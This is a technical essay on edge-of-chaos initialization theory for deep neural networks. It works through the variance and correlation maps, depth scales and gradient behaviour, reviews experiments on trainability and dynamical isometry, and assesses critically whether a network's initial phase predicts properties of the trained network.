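# Edge-of-chaos initialization theory and what it implies about trained neural networks

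## Random networks and the question asked of them

Edge-of-chaos initialization theory describes neural networks before training begins. Every network starts from random numbers, and the theory relates two settings of that random draw to how a pair of inputs changes as it passes through the layers. When the random weights are small, the two inputs become more alike with each layer (the ordered phase). When the weights are large, even similar inputs become less alike (the chaotic phase). The edge of chaos is the boundary between the two phases, and deep networks train best when they start on it, as Caesar notes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026).

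Some researchers have also concluded that the starting phase reveals something about the trained network, such as how simple a function it computes. An analyst might hope to learn about the trained network's internal structure as well. Neither inference follows from the mathematics of random networks alone.

### A fully connected network

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable constants. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as one score for each object the image might show. The simplest design is the fully connected network, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard vocabulary for it. The network's depth, L, is the number of hidden layers between the input and the output, and its width, N, is the number of units, or neurons, in each hidden layer.

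A neuron works in two steps. It multiplies the output of every neuron in the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation, z. It then passes z through a fixed curve φ, the activation function, and the result goes up to the next layer. For neuron i in layer l,

z_i^l = Σ_j W_ij^l φ(z_j^{l−1}) + b_i^l,

where j runs over the neurons of the layer below. In the first layer the raw inputs take the place of φ(z). Two common activation functions are tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and +1, and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The curve matters, because without it any stack of layers would amount to a single linear map.

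Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent changes each weight or bias w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing it with w − η ∂loss/∂w, where the step size η is the learning rate. Backpropagation computes these derivatives by starting at the output and working down through the layers, multiplying by new factors at each one. Both the input signal going up and the gradient coming down therefore have to survive passing through all the layers.

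*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of a deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule, which includes the random starting values. The phase of a network depends only on its architecture and starting values, so one can compute it before training. For the same reason, it is far from obvious that the phase says much about a trained network, which the data and task have also shaped.

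### The random draw

Gradient descent starts from random weights because neurons with identical weights would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another throughout training. The usual choice is to draw each bias from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_b², and each weight from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N.

The division by N keeps the size of the sum under control. Independent random terms add their variances, so for given outputs of the layer below, the variance of a pre-activation is

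Σ_j (σ_w²/N) φ(z_j)² + σ_b² = σ_w² × (average of φ(z_j)² over the layer below) + σ_b².

The variance of the pre-activations does not depend on the width. If σ_w² is 1.5, the biases are zero and the average of φ² is 0.4, the variance is 0.6, whether the layer has a hundred neurons or ten thousand. If each weight had variance 1.5 rather than 1.5 divided by the width, a layer of a thousand neurons would give a variance of 600 and pre-activations of a typical size around 24. At that size tanh is nearly flat, so its derivative, which multiplies every gradient passing back through the layer, is nearly zero.

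This corrects for width but not for depth. Each layer still multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on σ_w², and small departures from 1 compound across layers. Arbel and colleagues explain that the signal fades after several layers if the weights are too small and grows until the neurons saturate if they are too large, while gradients can vanish or explode. The remaining choices are σ_w² and σ_b², which are the two axes of the theory's phase diagram.

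### Why the pre-activations become Gaussian

Summing over many neurons also makes the problem tractable. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent terms follows a bell curve almost regardless of how the individual terms are distributed. Radford Neal applied this to networks with one hidden layer in 1994, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the argument to deep networks.

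With the layer below held fixed, a pre-activation is a sum of independent Gaussian weights with known multipliers, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is itself Gaussian. As Caesar points out, this is exact at any width. The variance, however, contains an average of φ² over the neurons of the layer below, and that average differs slightly between random networks. Across all draws, a pre-activation therefore follows a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not quite Gaussian. As N grows, the average settles on its expected value, with relative fluctuations of order 1/√N, and the mixture approaches a single Gaussian. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) briefly makes the same point for one hidden layer, where the sum over neurons restores, in the limit, the Gaussianity that the activation function destroys.

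The same argument then applies to each layer in turn. Lee and colleagues take the widths to infinity one at a time, starting from the bottom, so that each new layer's inputs are already Gaussian. The neurons in a layer all receive input from the same layer below, but in the limit they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) extends the limit to deep networks with non-Gaussian weights.

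At finite width, the first hidden layer is still exactly Gaussian because its inputs are fixed numbers, but later layers pick up errors. According to *Dropout Universality* (2026), these errors can accumulate roughly in proportion to the ratio of depth to width, L/N. The theory therefore requires the width to be large compared with the depth, and a network of 100 layers with 100 neurons each does not meet that requirement.

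Mean-field theory replaces every average over neurons with its expected value. That expected value is taken over many random draws, whereas an actual network is a single draw. To connect the two, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, use an assumption from statistical physics called self-averaging. Under this assumption, the spread of pre-activations across the neurons in a wide layer of one network matches the spread of a single neuron's pre-activation across many networks. Their simulations of individual tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed well with the mean-field formulas.

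The name "mean-field theory" is confusing because it refers both to the theory of initialization, which describes the ordered and chaotic phases, and to a body of work on how the distribution of neurons evolves during learning. The LessWrong post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* is partly about how its author missed the initialization literature because of the shared name. In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry and Lauren recommend mean-field methods to interpretability researchers, and they are referring to the theory of learning.

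### Two quantities

Once the pre-activations are Gaussian with mean zero, very few numbers describe them. For one input, the mean squared pre-activation in layer l is enough:

q^l = (1/N) Σ_i (z_i^l)².

Comparing two inputs, with pre-activations z and z′, also requires the average product (1/N) Σ_i z_i z′_i. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the mean squares of z and z′ gives the correlation c, which is 1 when the two sets of pre-activations are identical up to a positive scale factor and 0 when they are unrelated. When both inputs have the same q, the squared distance between them, per neuron, is 2q(1 − c). The variance map and the correlation map describe how q and c change from one layer to the next.

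In Lee and colleagues' derivation, the covariance of two inputs in one layer depends on only three numbers from the layer below: the two mean squares and the covariance. Once those numbers are fixed, the statistics of a random network don't depend on which pixels differed or whether the difference mattered. On average, the upper layers retain nothing about the relation between two inputs except their correlation.

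Suppose that two images of the digit 3 enter a network with a correlation of 0.9, and that an image of an 8 has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. If every one of these correlations is 0.9999999 fifty layers later, the three images produce nearly the same numbers in the top layer, and therefore nearly the same scores. If every correlation has instead settled at 0.2, the three images are easy to separate, but the two 3s are as far from each other as either is from the 8, so learning to label one 3 doesn't help with the other. In both cases the final correlation no longer depends on the initial one. With exact arithmetic, a tiny part of the original difference survives at any finite depth, but gradient descent has to find and amplify it. For this reason, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Deep Information Propagation* that a random network can be trained only if information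 about its inputs can pass all the way through.

### From recurrent networks to deep ones

In 1988 Haim Sompolinsky, A. Crisanti and H. J. Sommers studied a random recurrent network, one whose neurons feed back into each other over time, and found that its activity turns from steady to chaotic when the strength of the connections passes a critical value. Researchers came to expect such systems to compute best at or near this transition, and *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) still describes that expectation as general. In 2016 Poole and colleagues applied the analysis to deep networks, treating successive layers as successive moments in time, and found a transition from order to chaos as the variances of the weights and biases change. They were studying expressivity, or how complicated a function a deep network can compute. Within the year, Schoenholz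 and colleagues used the same formulas to study trainability, and tested them by training networks of up to 300 layers on two standard image datasets. Lee and colleagues then recognised the recursion in these formulas as the one that defines their Gaussian processes.

### The inference to the trained network

The founding papers made modest claims about trained networks. Poole and colleagues offered the random network as a "null model", a baseline for identifying what is peculiar to a trained network. This use doesn't require the two to resemble each other. Schoenholz and colleagues stressed that their experiments tested whether networks can be trained at all, not how well they perform on new data.

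Other work uses random networks to reason about trained ones. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) cites several works that use heuristic arguments to infer properties of trained networks from the biases of random ones. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and Hartmann (2024) suggest that the biases of untrained networks may offer a way to control what trained models compute. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) make the connection most explicitly in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They start from a prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes the function f. Raising the weight variance of a tanh network into the chaotic phase weakens this prior's bias toward simple functions, and they argue that the difference persists after training.

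Set out in full, the inference from the initial phase to the trained network has four premises:

1. The infinite-width formulas describe the real network at initialization.
2. The initial phase gives the untrained network some property, such as simplicity.
3. Training preserves that property.
4. The property measured is the one an analyst of the trained network cares about.

If all four hold, an analyst can reliably infer something about the trained network from its initial phase. If any one fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the theory no longer supports it. For instance, someone could train many networks from different weight variances, compare the results and find a dependable difference without using the infinite-width formulas.

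How well the formulas describe a real network depends partly on its size. Caesar calculates that at finite width N the edge of chaos lies at a larger weight variance than in the infinite-width theory, by an amount that falls off as 1/N over most of the line. The networks in Mingard and colleagues' main experiment had 10 layers of 40 neurons, so the ratio of depth to width, L/N, was a quarter, which is not small. However, their measured bias doesn't depend on the infinite-width theory, because they estimated P(f) by drawing a hundred million random networks and recording what each computed. They do rely on the theory for the label "chaotic".

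A claim that links a network's phase to a property must specify the property. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that random deep networks tend to give functions that are insensitive to large changes in the input. Such functions are simple by several measures, but not every simple function is likely. Teney and Hartmann trace the bias of untrained networks to components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalization (which rescales a layer's activity). If so, two networks in the same phase could have quite different biases.

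The boldest premise is that training preserves the property, since the purpose of training is to change what the network computes. On a strong reading, this means that a trained network is simple because the untrained one was. On a weaker reading, it means that if two networks are trained on the same data, the one that started with the stronger bias ends with the simpler function, however much both have changed. The weaker reading would be enough for an analyst who knows how a network was initialized, and it is the one that Mingard and colleagues' argument supports. They consider only functions that fit the training data perfectly. Since these functions all fit the data equally well, any preference among them has to come from P(f). This holds exactly for an ideal procedure that draws networks at random and keeps those that fit. For gradient descent it is an approximation, and its accuracy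 has to be tested empirically.

P(f) concerns a network's outputs, but the analyst may want to know how the network produces them. Mingard and colleagues measure a function's complexity by how far one can compress the list of its outputs for all 128 possible inputs, so two networks with the same outputs score the same, however different their weights and hidden layers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from those weights and hidden layers how a network arrives at its outputs. Simon and colleagues expect it and the mathematical theory of learning to support each other, as biology and physics do. But a simple function can have a complicated implementation, so a result about a function's complexity does not yet establish how complex its implementation is.

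## The ordered phase, the chaotic phase and the depth scale

The phase of a very wide random network depends on the slope of its correlation map at a single point. That slope depends on the size of the pre-activations, which the variance map determines.

### The variance map

In a wide layer the pre-activations are Gaussian with variance q, so they have the same distribution as √q ζ, where ζ is a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, variance 1). In the formula for the variance of a pre-activation, replacing the average over neurons with the expected value E over ζ gives the variance map:

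q^l = σ_w² E[φ(√q^{l−1} ζ)²] + σ_b².

With tanh as the activation function, the right-hand side rises more and more slowly with q and never exceeds σ_w² + σ_b². If there are biases, it starts above zero and therefore equals q at exactly one value, the fixed point q*. Caesar uses σ_w² = 1.761 and σ_b² = 0.05 as a test case. The fixed point is then q* = 0.570, because tanh² averages 0.295 there and 1.761 × 0.295 + 0.05 ≈ 0.570. An input that starts with q = 1 has q = 0.744 one layer later, then 0.651, 0.610 and 0.590. Near the fixed point, each layer roughly halves the remaining gap, so after a few layers q barely depends on the size of the input.

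Without biases, q = 0 is always a fixed point of the tanh network. When σ_w² is 1 or less, it is the only fixed point, and every signal shrinks to zero. When σ_w² is greater than 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until they converge to a nonzero q*.

### The correlation map

When two inputs pass through the same network and the pre-activation variance of each has reached q*, the average product of their pre-activations can be calculated in the same way as the variance. It is σ_w² times the average of φ(z)φ(z′) over the layer below, plus σ_b². The bias contributes its full variance because both inputs receive the same bias.

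Computing that average requires two Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation c. Two independent standard Gaussians, ζ₁ and ζ₂, are enough to build them:

u = √q* ζ₁ and u′ = √q* (c ζ₁ + √(1 − c²) ζ₂).

Dividing the average product by q* turns it into a correlation, which gives the correlation map:

c^{l+1} = f(c^l), where f(c) = (σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)] + σ_b²) / q*.

At c = 1 the ζ₂ term vanishes and u′ equals u. The numerator is then the right-hand side of the variance map evaluated at q*, which equals q*, so f(1) = 1. This holds for every activation function and all variances for which q* exists and is not zero. This is expected because if two inputs have identical pre-activations in one layer, every later layer performs the same calculation on both. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*,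 compare the state of identical pre-activations to an absorbing state in physics, which a system can enter but never leave.

Two different inputs almost never become exactly identical, so what matters is whether a pair with c slightly below 1 moves toward 1 or away from it. That depends on the slope of f at c = 1. To find the slope, differentiate φ(u′) with respect to c, which gives

√q* φ′(u′) (ζ₁ − c ζ₂ / √(1 − c²)),

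where φ′ is the derivative of φ. Multiply by φ(u), take the expected value, and apply the identity E[ζ g(ζ)] = E[g′(ζ)], which holds for any smooth function g of a standard Gaussian that does not grow too fast. The ζ₁ term produces q* E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] plus a term containing the second derivative φ″, and the ζ₂ term cancels the latter. What remains is

f′(c) = σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)].

At c = 1 the two factors coincide, and the slope is

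χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²].

A more direct argument shows why χ₁ measures stretching. If the two inputs differ by a small amount δ at a neuron, the neuron's outputs differ by about φ′(z)δ. The next layer sums these differences with random weights, and the biases cancel. The squared distance between the inputs therefore changes by a factor of σ_w² times the average of φ′², which is χ₁, and Poole and colleagues describe it as a stretch factor.

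### Two phases

The edge of chaos, the curve where χ₁ = 1, divides the plane of σ_w² and σ_b² into two phases. In the ordered phase, χ₁ is below 1, so a small gap between two inputs shrinks with every layer and c = 1 is a stable fixed point. In the chaotic phase, χ₁ is above 1, so the gap grows and c = 1 is unstable.

For tanh, the shape of f extends this from nearly identical inputs to any pair with a positive correlation. Between c = 0 and c = 1 the curve is convex (it bends upward), so it lies above its tangent at c = 1. In the ordered phase that tangent has a slope below 1, so f(c) stays above c until c = 1, and every such pair moves toward a correlation of 1. In the chaotic phase, f(c) is below c just to the left of c = 1. But f(0) is σ_b²/q*, which is positive if there are biases, so f(c) must equal c at some point in between. This second fixed point, c*, is stable.

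For example, when σ_b² = 0.05 and σ_w² = 1.5, χ₁ is about 0.94 and all inputs converge. When σ_w² rises to 2.5, χ₁ is about 1.13 and c* is about 0.45.

The biases make the representations of two inputs more similar, because each neuron adds the same constant to both, while the curvature of tanh makes them less similar. Increasing σ_w² moves the network toward chaos because it pushes the pre-activations further into the curved part of tanh and makes the biases a smaller part of the total. Poole and colleagues describe how c* falls as the weights grow, until the weights dominate the biases and the representations become almost uncorrelated. Without biases, nothing counteracts the curvature, and the network is chaotic for any σ_w² above 1.

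The two phases also produce different functions. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, plotted the outputs of random networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons for inputs from a square. In the ordered phase, the outputs were nearly constant. In the chaotic phase, they varied sharply, and in the limit of infinite width and depth, the function is discontinuous everywhere.

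### Computing a point on the edge

Caesar's recipe starts from q* and calculates the variances σ_w² and σ_b² that make χ₁ = 1. Choosing the variances first would require solving for q* every time. Let V be the average of φ² and P the average of φ′² when the pre-activations have variance q*. Setting χ₁ = 1 gives σ_w² = 1/P, and the variance map then gives σ_b² = q* − V/P.

For tanh, φ′ is 1 − tanh². Averaging tanh² and (1 − tanh²)² over a Gaussian with variance q* = 0.570, by numerical integration, gives V = 0.295 and P = 0.568. The point on the edge with this q* therefore has σ_w² = 1/0.568 = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.570 − 0.295/0.568, or about 0.05, so Caesar's test case is on the edge. To find the edge for a particular bias variance, Hayou and colleagues start from q = 0, repeatedly replace q with σ_b² + V/P until it stops changing, and then set σ_w² = 1/P.

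The edge for tanh starts at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, and *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) proves that its slope is zero there. Expanding the recipe for small q* gives σ_w² of about 1 + 2q* and σ_b² of about (4/3)q*³, so the edge stays nearly flat at first. At σ_w² = 1.24, the bias variance on the edge is only about 0.002. The edge rises faster further along. Tamai and colleagues place it at σ_w = 1.396 for σ_b = 0.3, which corresponds to variances of 1.95 and 0.09.

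### The depth scale

The phase determines where the correlation ends up, but a real network has a finite number of layers, so the speed matters too. Let ε = 1 − c be the gap between the correlation and 1. In the ordered phase, once ε is small, the correlation map is nearly a straight line with slope χ₁, and

ε^{l+1} ≈ χ₁ ε^l.

After l layers the gap has shrunk by a factor of χ₁^l. Writing this as e^{−l/ξ_c} defines the depth scale:

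ξ_c = −1 / ln χ₁.

If χ₁ = 0.9, the depth scale is about 9.5 layers, and half a percent of the original gap remains after fifty layers. If χ₁ = 0.99, the depth scale is about 100 layers, and 60 percent of the gap remains after fifty layers.

As χ₁ approaches 1, its logarithm approaches zero and the depth scale grows without limit. According to Tamai and colleagues, the depth scale is inversely proportional to the distance between σ_w and its critical value, so halving that distance doubles it. In the tanh example with σ_b² = 0.05, the depth scale is about 16 layers at σ_w² = 1.5 and about 75 at 1.7, and it becomes infinite at 1.761. Correlations still change with depth at that point, but they no longer approach their limit exponentially, and how quickly differences fade depends on the activation function.

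In the chaotic phase the correlation approaches c* instead of 1, so the depth scale depends on the slope at c*. Schoenholz and colleagues derived the general formula, ξ_c = −1/ln f′(c*), which reduces to the earlier one when c* = 1. In the example with σ_w² = 2.5, the slope at c* is about 0.92 and the depth scale is about 12 layers. A network can lose information about how similar its inputs were as quickly in the chaotic phase as in the ordered one.

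The variance map has its own depth scale, ξ_q, which stays finite at the edge for tanh. The map's slope at the fixed point is χ₁ + σ_w² E[φ″φ], and for tanh the second term is negative because the curve flattens. At Caesar's point on the edge the slope is about 0.52, so ξ_q is only 1.5 layers. This short depth scale justifies assuming in the correlation map that both inputs have already reached q*.

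Schoenholz and colleagues checked both depth scales by iterating the two maps numerically from q = 0.8 and c = 0.6, for weight variances from 0.1 to 3, and found good agreement. This confirms the straight-line approximation but doesn't show whether real networks follow the maps. Poole and colleagues tested that with simulations, in which q often settled within 4 layers and correlations typically took about 20, as the maps predict.

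### Gradients on the way down

Let g_i^l be the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation of neuron i in layer l. Backpropagation computes it from the layer above:

g_i^l = φ′(z_i^l) Σ_j W_ji^{l+1} g_j^{l+1}.

The sum contains N terms, and each weight has variance σ_w²/N. Squaring both sides and taking expected values therefore gives the mean square of g in the layer above multiplied by σ_w² E[φ′²], which is again χ₁. At χ₁ = 0.9, a hundred layers shrink the squared gradient to about 3 parts in 100,000 of its starting value, and the gradient itself to about half a percent. At χ₁ = 1.1, they multiply the squared gradient by about 14,000 and the gradient by about 117. A learning rate that suits the top layers is then far too small for the bottom ones in the first case and far too large in the second.

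The calculation treats the weights as independent of the gradients they multiply. This is an approximation, because the same weights also carried the signal forward to the output, where the gradient starts. Schoenholz and colleagues tested it on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons each, using the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The squared gradients shrank or grew exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates except near the edge, where the networks' finite width mattered.

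Caesar later showed that the correspondence doesn't need the assumption. The forward pass multiplies a small difference between two inputs by a matrix J, the product of the weights and slopes of all the layers. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transpose of J. A matrix and its transpose stretch vectors by the same set of factors, so the amount by which they stretch a vector with a random direction has the same distribution. The correspondence is therefore exact at any width, provided the gradient at the output points in a random direction unrelated to the network. The gradient of a real loss doesn't quite satisfy that condition, but in Caesar's measurements on MNIST the difference was too small to detect.

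The correspondence holds only for small differences between inputs. In the chaotic phase, the distance between two inputs stops growing once their correlation reaches c*, because tanh is bounded. Backpropagation is linear in the gradient, so the gradient has no such limit. With σ_w² = 2.5 and σ_b² = 0.05, the squared gradient grows by a factor of e about every 8 layers, all the way back to the first layer.

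Gradient descent also combines the gradients from different inputs. Schoenholz and colleagues found that the covariance between two inputs' gradients is multiplied at each layer by the slope of the correlation map, which is 0.92 in this example, while each squared gradient is multiplied by 1.13. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore multiplied by about 0.81 per layer and falls to about an eighth of its original value after ten layers. Deep in a chaotic network, the weight change that would correct the output for one image is almost unrelated to the change needed for another. In the ordered phase, the gradients for different images become nearly parallel, but they also become very small.

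### Curvature and expressivity

Poole and colleagues studied expressivity by tracking the image of a circle of inputs through the layers. The image contracts toward a point in the ordered phase and becomes a long, tangled curve in the chaotic phase.

A curve can be long without being complicated, so they also measured how much it bends. As a point travels once around a circle, its direction of motion turns through 2π in total, whatever the circle's size, because a larger circle is longer but proportionally flatter. In a chaotic network, each layer stretches the curve, multiplying the square of its length by χ₁. The stretching flattens existing bends, but the curvature of tanh adds new ones, so the local curvature settles at a constant value while the length keeps growing. The total turning therefore grows exponentially with depth, doubling about every 11 layers when χ₁ is 1.13. In the ordered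 phase, each layer adds less turning than the one before, and the total levels off.

They also proved that the length of the curve in a network with a single hidden layer, scaled for the number of neurons, can increase at most with the square root of the width, whatever the weights are. Such a network would therefore have to be exponentially wide to match the growth that a deep network achieves with far fewer neurons by adding layers.

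"Expressivity" here means the complexity of the functions that a random network typically computes. The initial variances don't limit what a network can represent, since training can move the weights to any values, and a network that starts in the ordered phase can in principle reach every function that a chaotic one can. High expressivity also doesn't imply that the network computes anything useful. The bends in the curve come from random weights and are unrelated to, for example, the boundary between images of a 3 and images of an 8. The result shows that depth makes complicated functions available, but not that a trained network will compute one.

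The title of their paper uses the term "transient chaos" because chaos normally refers to behavior over unlimited time, while a feedforward network has only as many steps as it has layers. The usual measure of chaos is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which the logarithm of a small separation grows. A positive exponent indicates chaos. In a very wide network, the exponent is half of ln χ₁, since χ₁ multiplies squared distances. The separation stops changing at the network's output.

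### Other edges with similar names

The phrase "edge of chaos" has its ordinary meaning in a random recurrent network, because the activity continues indefinitely. *Critical Organization of p-Adic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the condition for chaos in recurrent and deep networks. A recurrent network of n tanh neurons whose connections have variance g²/n becomes chaotic at g = 1, just as a deep tanh network without biases does at σ_w² = 1. The mathematics is closely related, but a recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, whereas a deep network has different weights in each layer.

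The phrase "edge of chaos" comes from work on cellular automata, grids of cells that update according to a fixed table of rules. Christopher Langton proposed that automata capable of complex computation lie near a transition between ordered and chaotic behavior, and Norman Packard reported that simulated evolution favors rules near that transition. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment, got very different results and concluded that Packard's interpretation was probably wrong. The case for initializing deep networks near χ₁ = 1 doesn't depend on this dispute, because it rests on how signals and gradients behave and makes no general claim about computation.

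Neuroscientists have hypothesized that the brain operates near the edge of chaos. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) describes recordings in which the largest Lyapunov exponent stayed near the threshold of instability in awake subjects and became more negative under anesthesia. But "criticality" in the brain can also refer to avalanches, which are bursts of activity that spread from neuron to neuron. In the simulated spiking network of *Is cortical criticality unique?* (2016), the critical point for avalanches was not at the edge of chaos.

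The "edge of stability" is the easiest to confuse with the edge of chaos, because it also concerns the training of deep networks. It depends on the learning rate η and the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the loss is λw²/2 for a single weight w, the sharpness is λ, and a step of gradient descent replaces w with (1 − ηλ)w. When λ exceeds 2/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1, so w overshoots the minimum by more at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is a sharpness of 200. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that in real networks the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, while the loss continues to fall unevenly.

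The edge of chaos and the edge of stability each mark the point where repeated multiplication changes from shrinking a distance to enlarging it. At the edge of chaos, this is the distance between two inputs as they pass from layer to layer, before any training. At the edge of stability, it is the weights' distance from a minimum, which changes from one training step to the next. The starting weights can affect whether a network reaches the edge of stability. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) trained ReLU networks on 5,000 images. Under the standard way of scaling the weights, networks with a large initial weight variance never reached the edge of stability, even when the loss had become very small.

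## What the depth scale predicts about training

If a network can be trained only when information can pass through it, then the depth scale ξ_c, which is computed from the activation function and the two variances, should limit how deep a trainable network can be. Networks much deeper than ξ_c should be hard to train, whatever the data.

### Networks of up to 300 layers

To test this, Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They held the bias variance at 0.05 and varied the weight variance from 1, in the ordered phase, to 4, deep in the chaotic phase. The edge between the phases is at 1.76. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, and with RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's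 step by the recent size of its gradient. For each combination of depth and weight variance, they recorded training accuracy after a fixed number of steps, between 200 and 14,000 in their main comparisons.

Networks trained successfully when their depth was at most about 6ξ_c. This limit did not obviously depend on the dataset, the optimizer or the length of training, and networks closer to the edge of chaos appeared to learn faster. For the depth scales calculated earlier, the limit is about 96 layers at a weight variance of 1.5, about 450 at 1.7 and about 72 at 2.5. A 300-layer network should therefore train at 1.7 but not at 1.5 or 2.5.

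The theory predicts ξ_c but not the factor of 6. Schoenholz and colleagues found the factor by plotting multiples of ξ_c over their results, and they left it unexplained. In the ordered phase, 6ξ_c layers reduce 1 − c by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Because 1 − c is proportional to a squared distance, the distance between two inputs shrinks only about twentyfold, and so does the gradient as it passes back through the layers. It is plausible that training can make up a loss of that size but not one many times larger. However, this arithmetic does not explain why the factor is 6 in particular, and a different training procedure might move the boundary.

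In the ordered phase, ξ_c also sets the rate at which gradients vanish, so those runs can't show whether training fails because differences between inputs are lost or because gradients are too small. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, separates the two causes, and the trainable depth still followed ξ_c when dropout was used.

These results all concern training accuracy, which the experiments were designed to measure. The networks in each set-up eventually fit the training set perfectly, with test accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10, but Schoenholz and colleagues don't report how test accuracy varies with distance from the edge.

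They tried learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² in factors of ten and chose 10⁻³ for SGD up to about 200 layers, 10⁻⁴ for deeper networks and 10⁻⁵ for RMSProp. At a given depth, they used the same learning rate for every weight variance, although gradients are far larger in chaotic networks. At a weight variance of 2.5, for example, a gradient grows roughly eightyfold over 72 layers. Some of the training failures in chaotic networks could therefore come from steps that were too large.

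### Saturation along the edge

The depth scale is infinite everywhere on the edge, so it can't distinguish one critical network from another. These networks do differ in q*, which rises along the edge. A large q* saturates most tanh neurons, while a very small one leaves the network close to linear. *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* proposes an intermediate q*, at which the neurons' outputs spread as evenly as possible between −1 and 1. An even spread has the highest entropy, which suggests that the layer can represent the most distinct states.

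To find it, one minimizes the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For Gaussian pre-activations with variance q, the relative entropy of the uniform distribution with respect to the distribution of tanh(z) is

½ ln(8πq) + π²/(24q) − 2.

Its derivative is zero at q = π²/12, or about 0.822. At that variance tanh² averages 0.359, so the variance map turns the condition q* = 0.822 into a straight line in the phase diagram:

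σ_b² = 0.822 − 0.359 σ_w².

This "line of uniformity" crosses the edge of chaos at σ_w² = 2.00 and σ_b² = 0.104.

In tanh networks with 100 layers of 784 neurons trained on MNIST, all points on the edge to the left of the crossing did equally well, except at the nearly linear end, and accuracy fell only some way to the right of the crossing. With a learning rate of about 10⁻³, the fall came near σ_w² = 2.5, while smaller learning rates moved it as far as ten times beyond the crossing. On CIFAR-10 the decline was much more gradual. If an even spread were itself an advantage, accuracy on MNIST should have peaked near the crossing, and it didn't. The line is therefore better read as a rough warning of saturation than as an optimum.

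300-layer networks away from the edge learned poorly whether or not they were near the line. The effect also appeared in networks with one or two hidden layers of 8 neurons each, which are too shallow for differences between inputs to fade. Their accuracy held steady until the weight variance reached a threshold, then declined. The threshold fell as the bias variance rose, as predicted, but for one hidden layer it was about twice the predicted value.

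The paper concludes that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for optimal trainability. Optimal trainability here includes speed, since the comparison stops after 30 or 100 passes through the data, and the paper acknowledges that the differences in accuracy might disappear with unlimited training. Criticality is necessary only for deep networks. Under the 6ξ_c rule, a ten-layer network in the ordered phase can train with χ₁ as low as 0.55.

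### Dynamical isometry

Criticality also doesn't determine how much a network's stretching of small input changes varies with their direction. The input-output Jacobian J is the matrix that maps a small change in the input to the resulting change in the output, and its singular values are the stretch factors in different directions. Setting χ₁ = 1 fixes only the mean of their squares. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) applies a stronger condition from earlier work on fully connected networks, called dynamical isometry, in which all the singular values of J are close to 1.

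A linear network shows the difference. If its layers are very wide and of equal width, and its weights are Gaussian with σ_w² = 1, the squared singular values of J have a mean of 1 at every depth, but their variance grows by 1 with each layer. After 100 layers the variance is 100. J then stretches a few directions strongly and shrinks most toward zero. A learning rate small enough for the stretched directions barely changes the others, so training is slow even though the average gradient neither vanishes nor explodes.

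Random orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. In a linear network they keep every singular value at exactly 1. A tanh network also multiplies by the slopes φ′(z), which are close to 1 only if q* is small. Dynamical isometry is therefore easier to achieve at the nearly linear end of the edge, far from the line of uniformity.

Xiao and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which each neuron reads a small patch of the image and the same weights apply at every position. Each layer has many channels, each with its own weights, and the number of channels replaces width in the theory. The phase diagram is the same as for fully connected networks. In a first experiment on MNIST, with depths from 10 to 600, the trainable region again matched 6ξ_c. At the bias variance used, 0.00002, the edge lies at a weight variance of about 1.05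 and q* is only about 0.025.

They then compared two critical networks of 4,000 layers with the same weight variance. With Gaussian weights, accuracy on MNIST was still below 60% after 90,000 steps, while with orthogonal weights it reached 95% after 10,000. The depth scale ξ_c was infinite for both networks, so it could not have predicted the difference.

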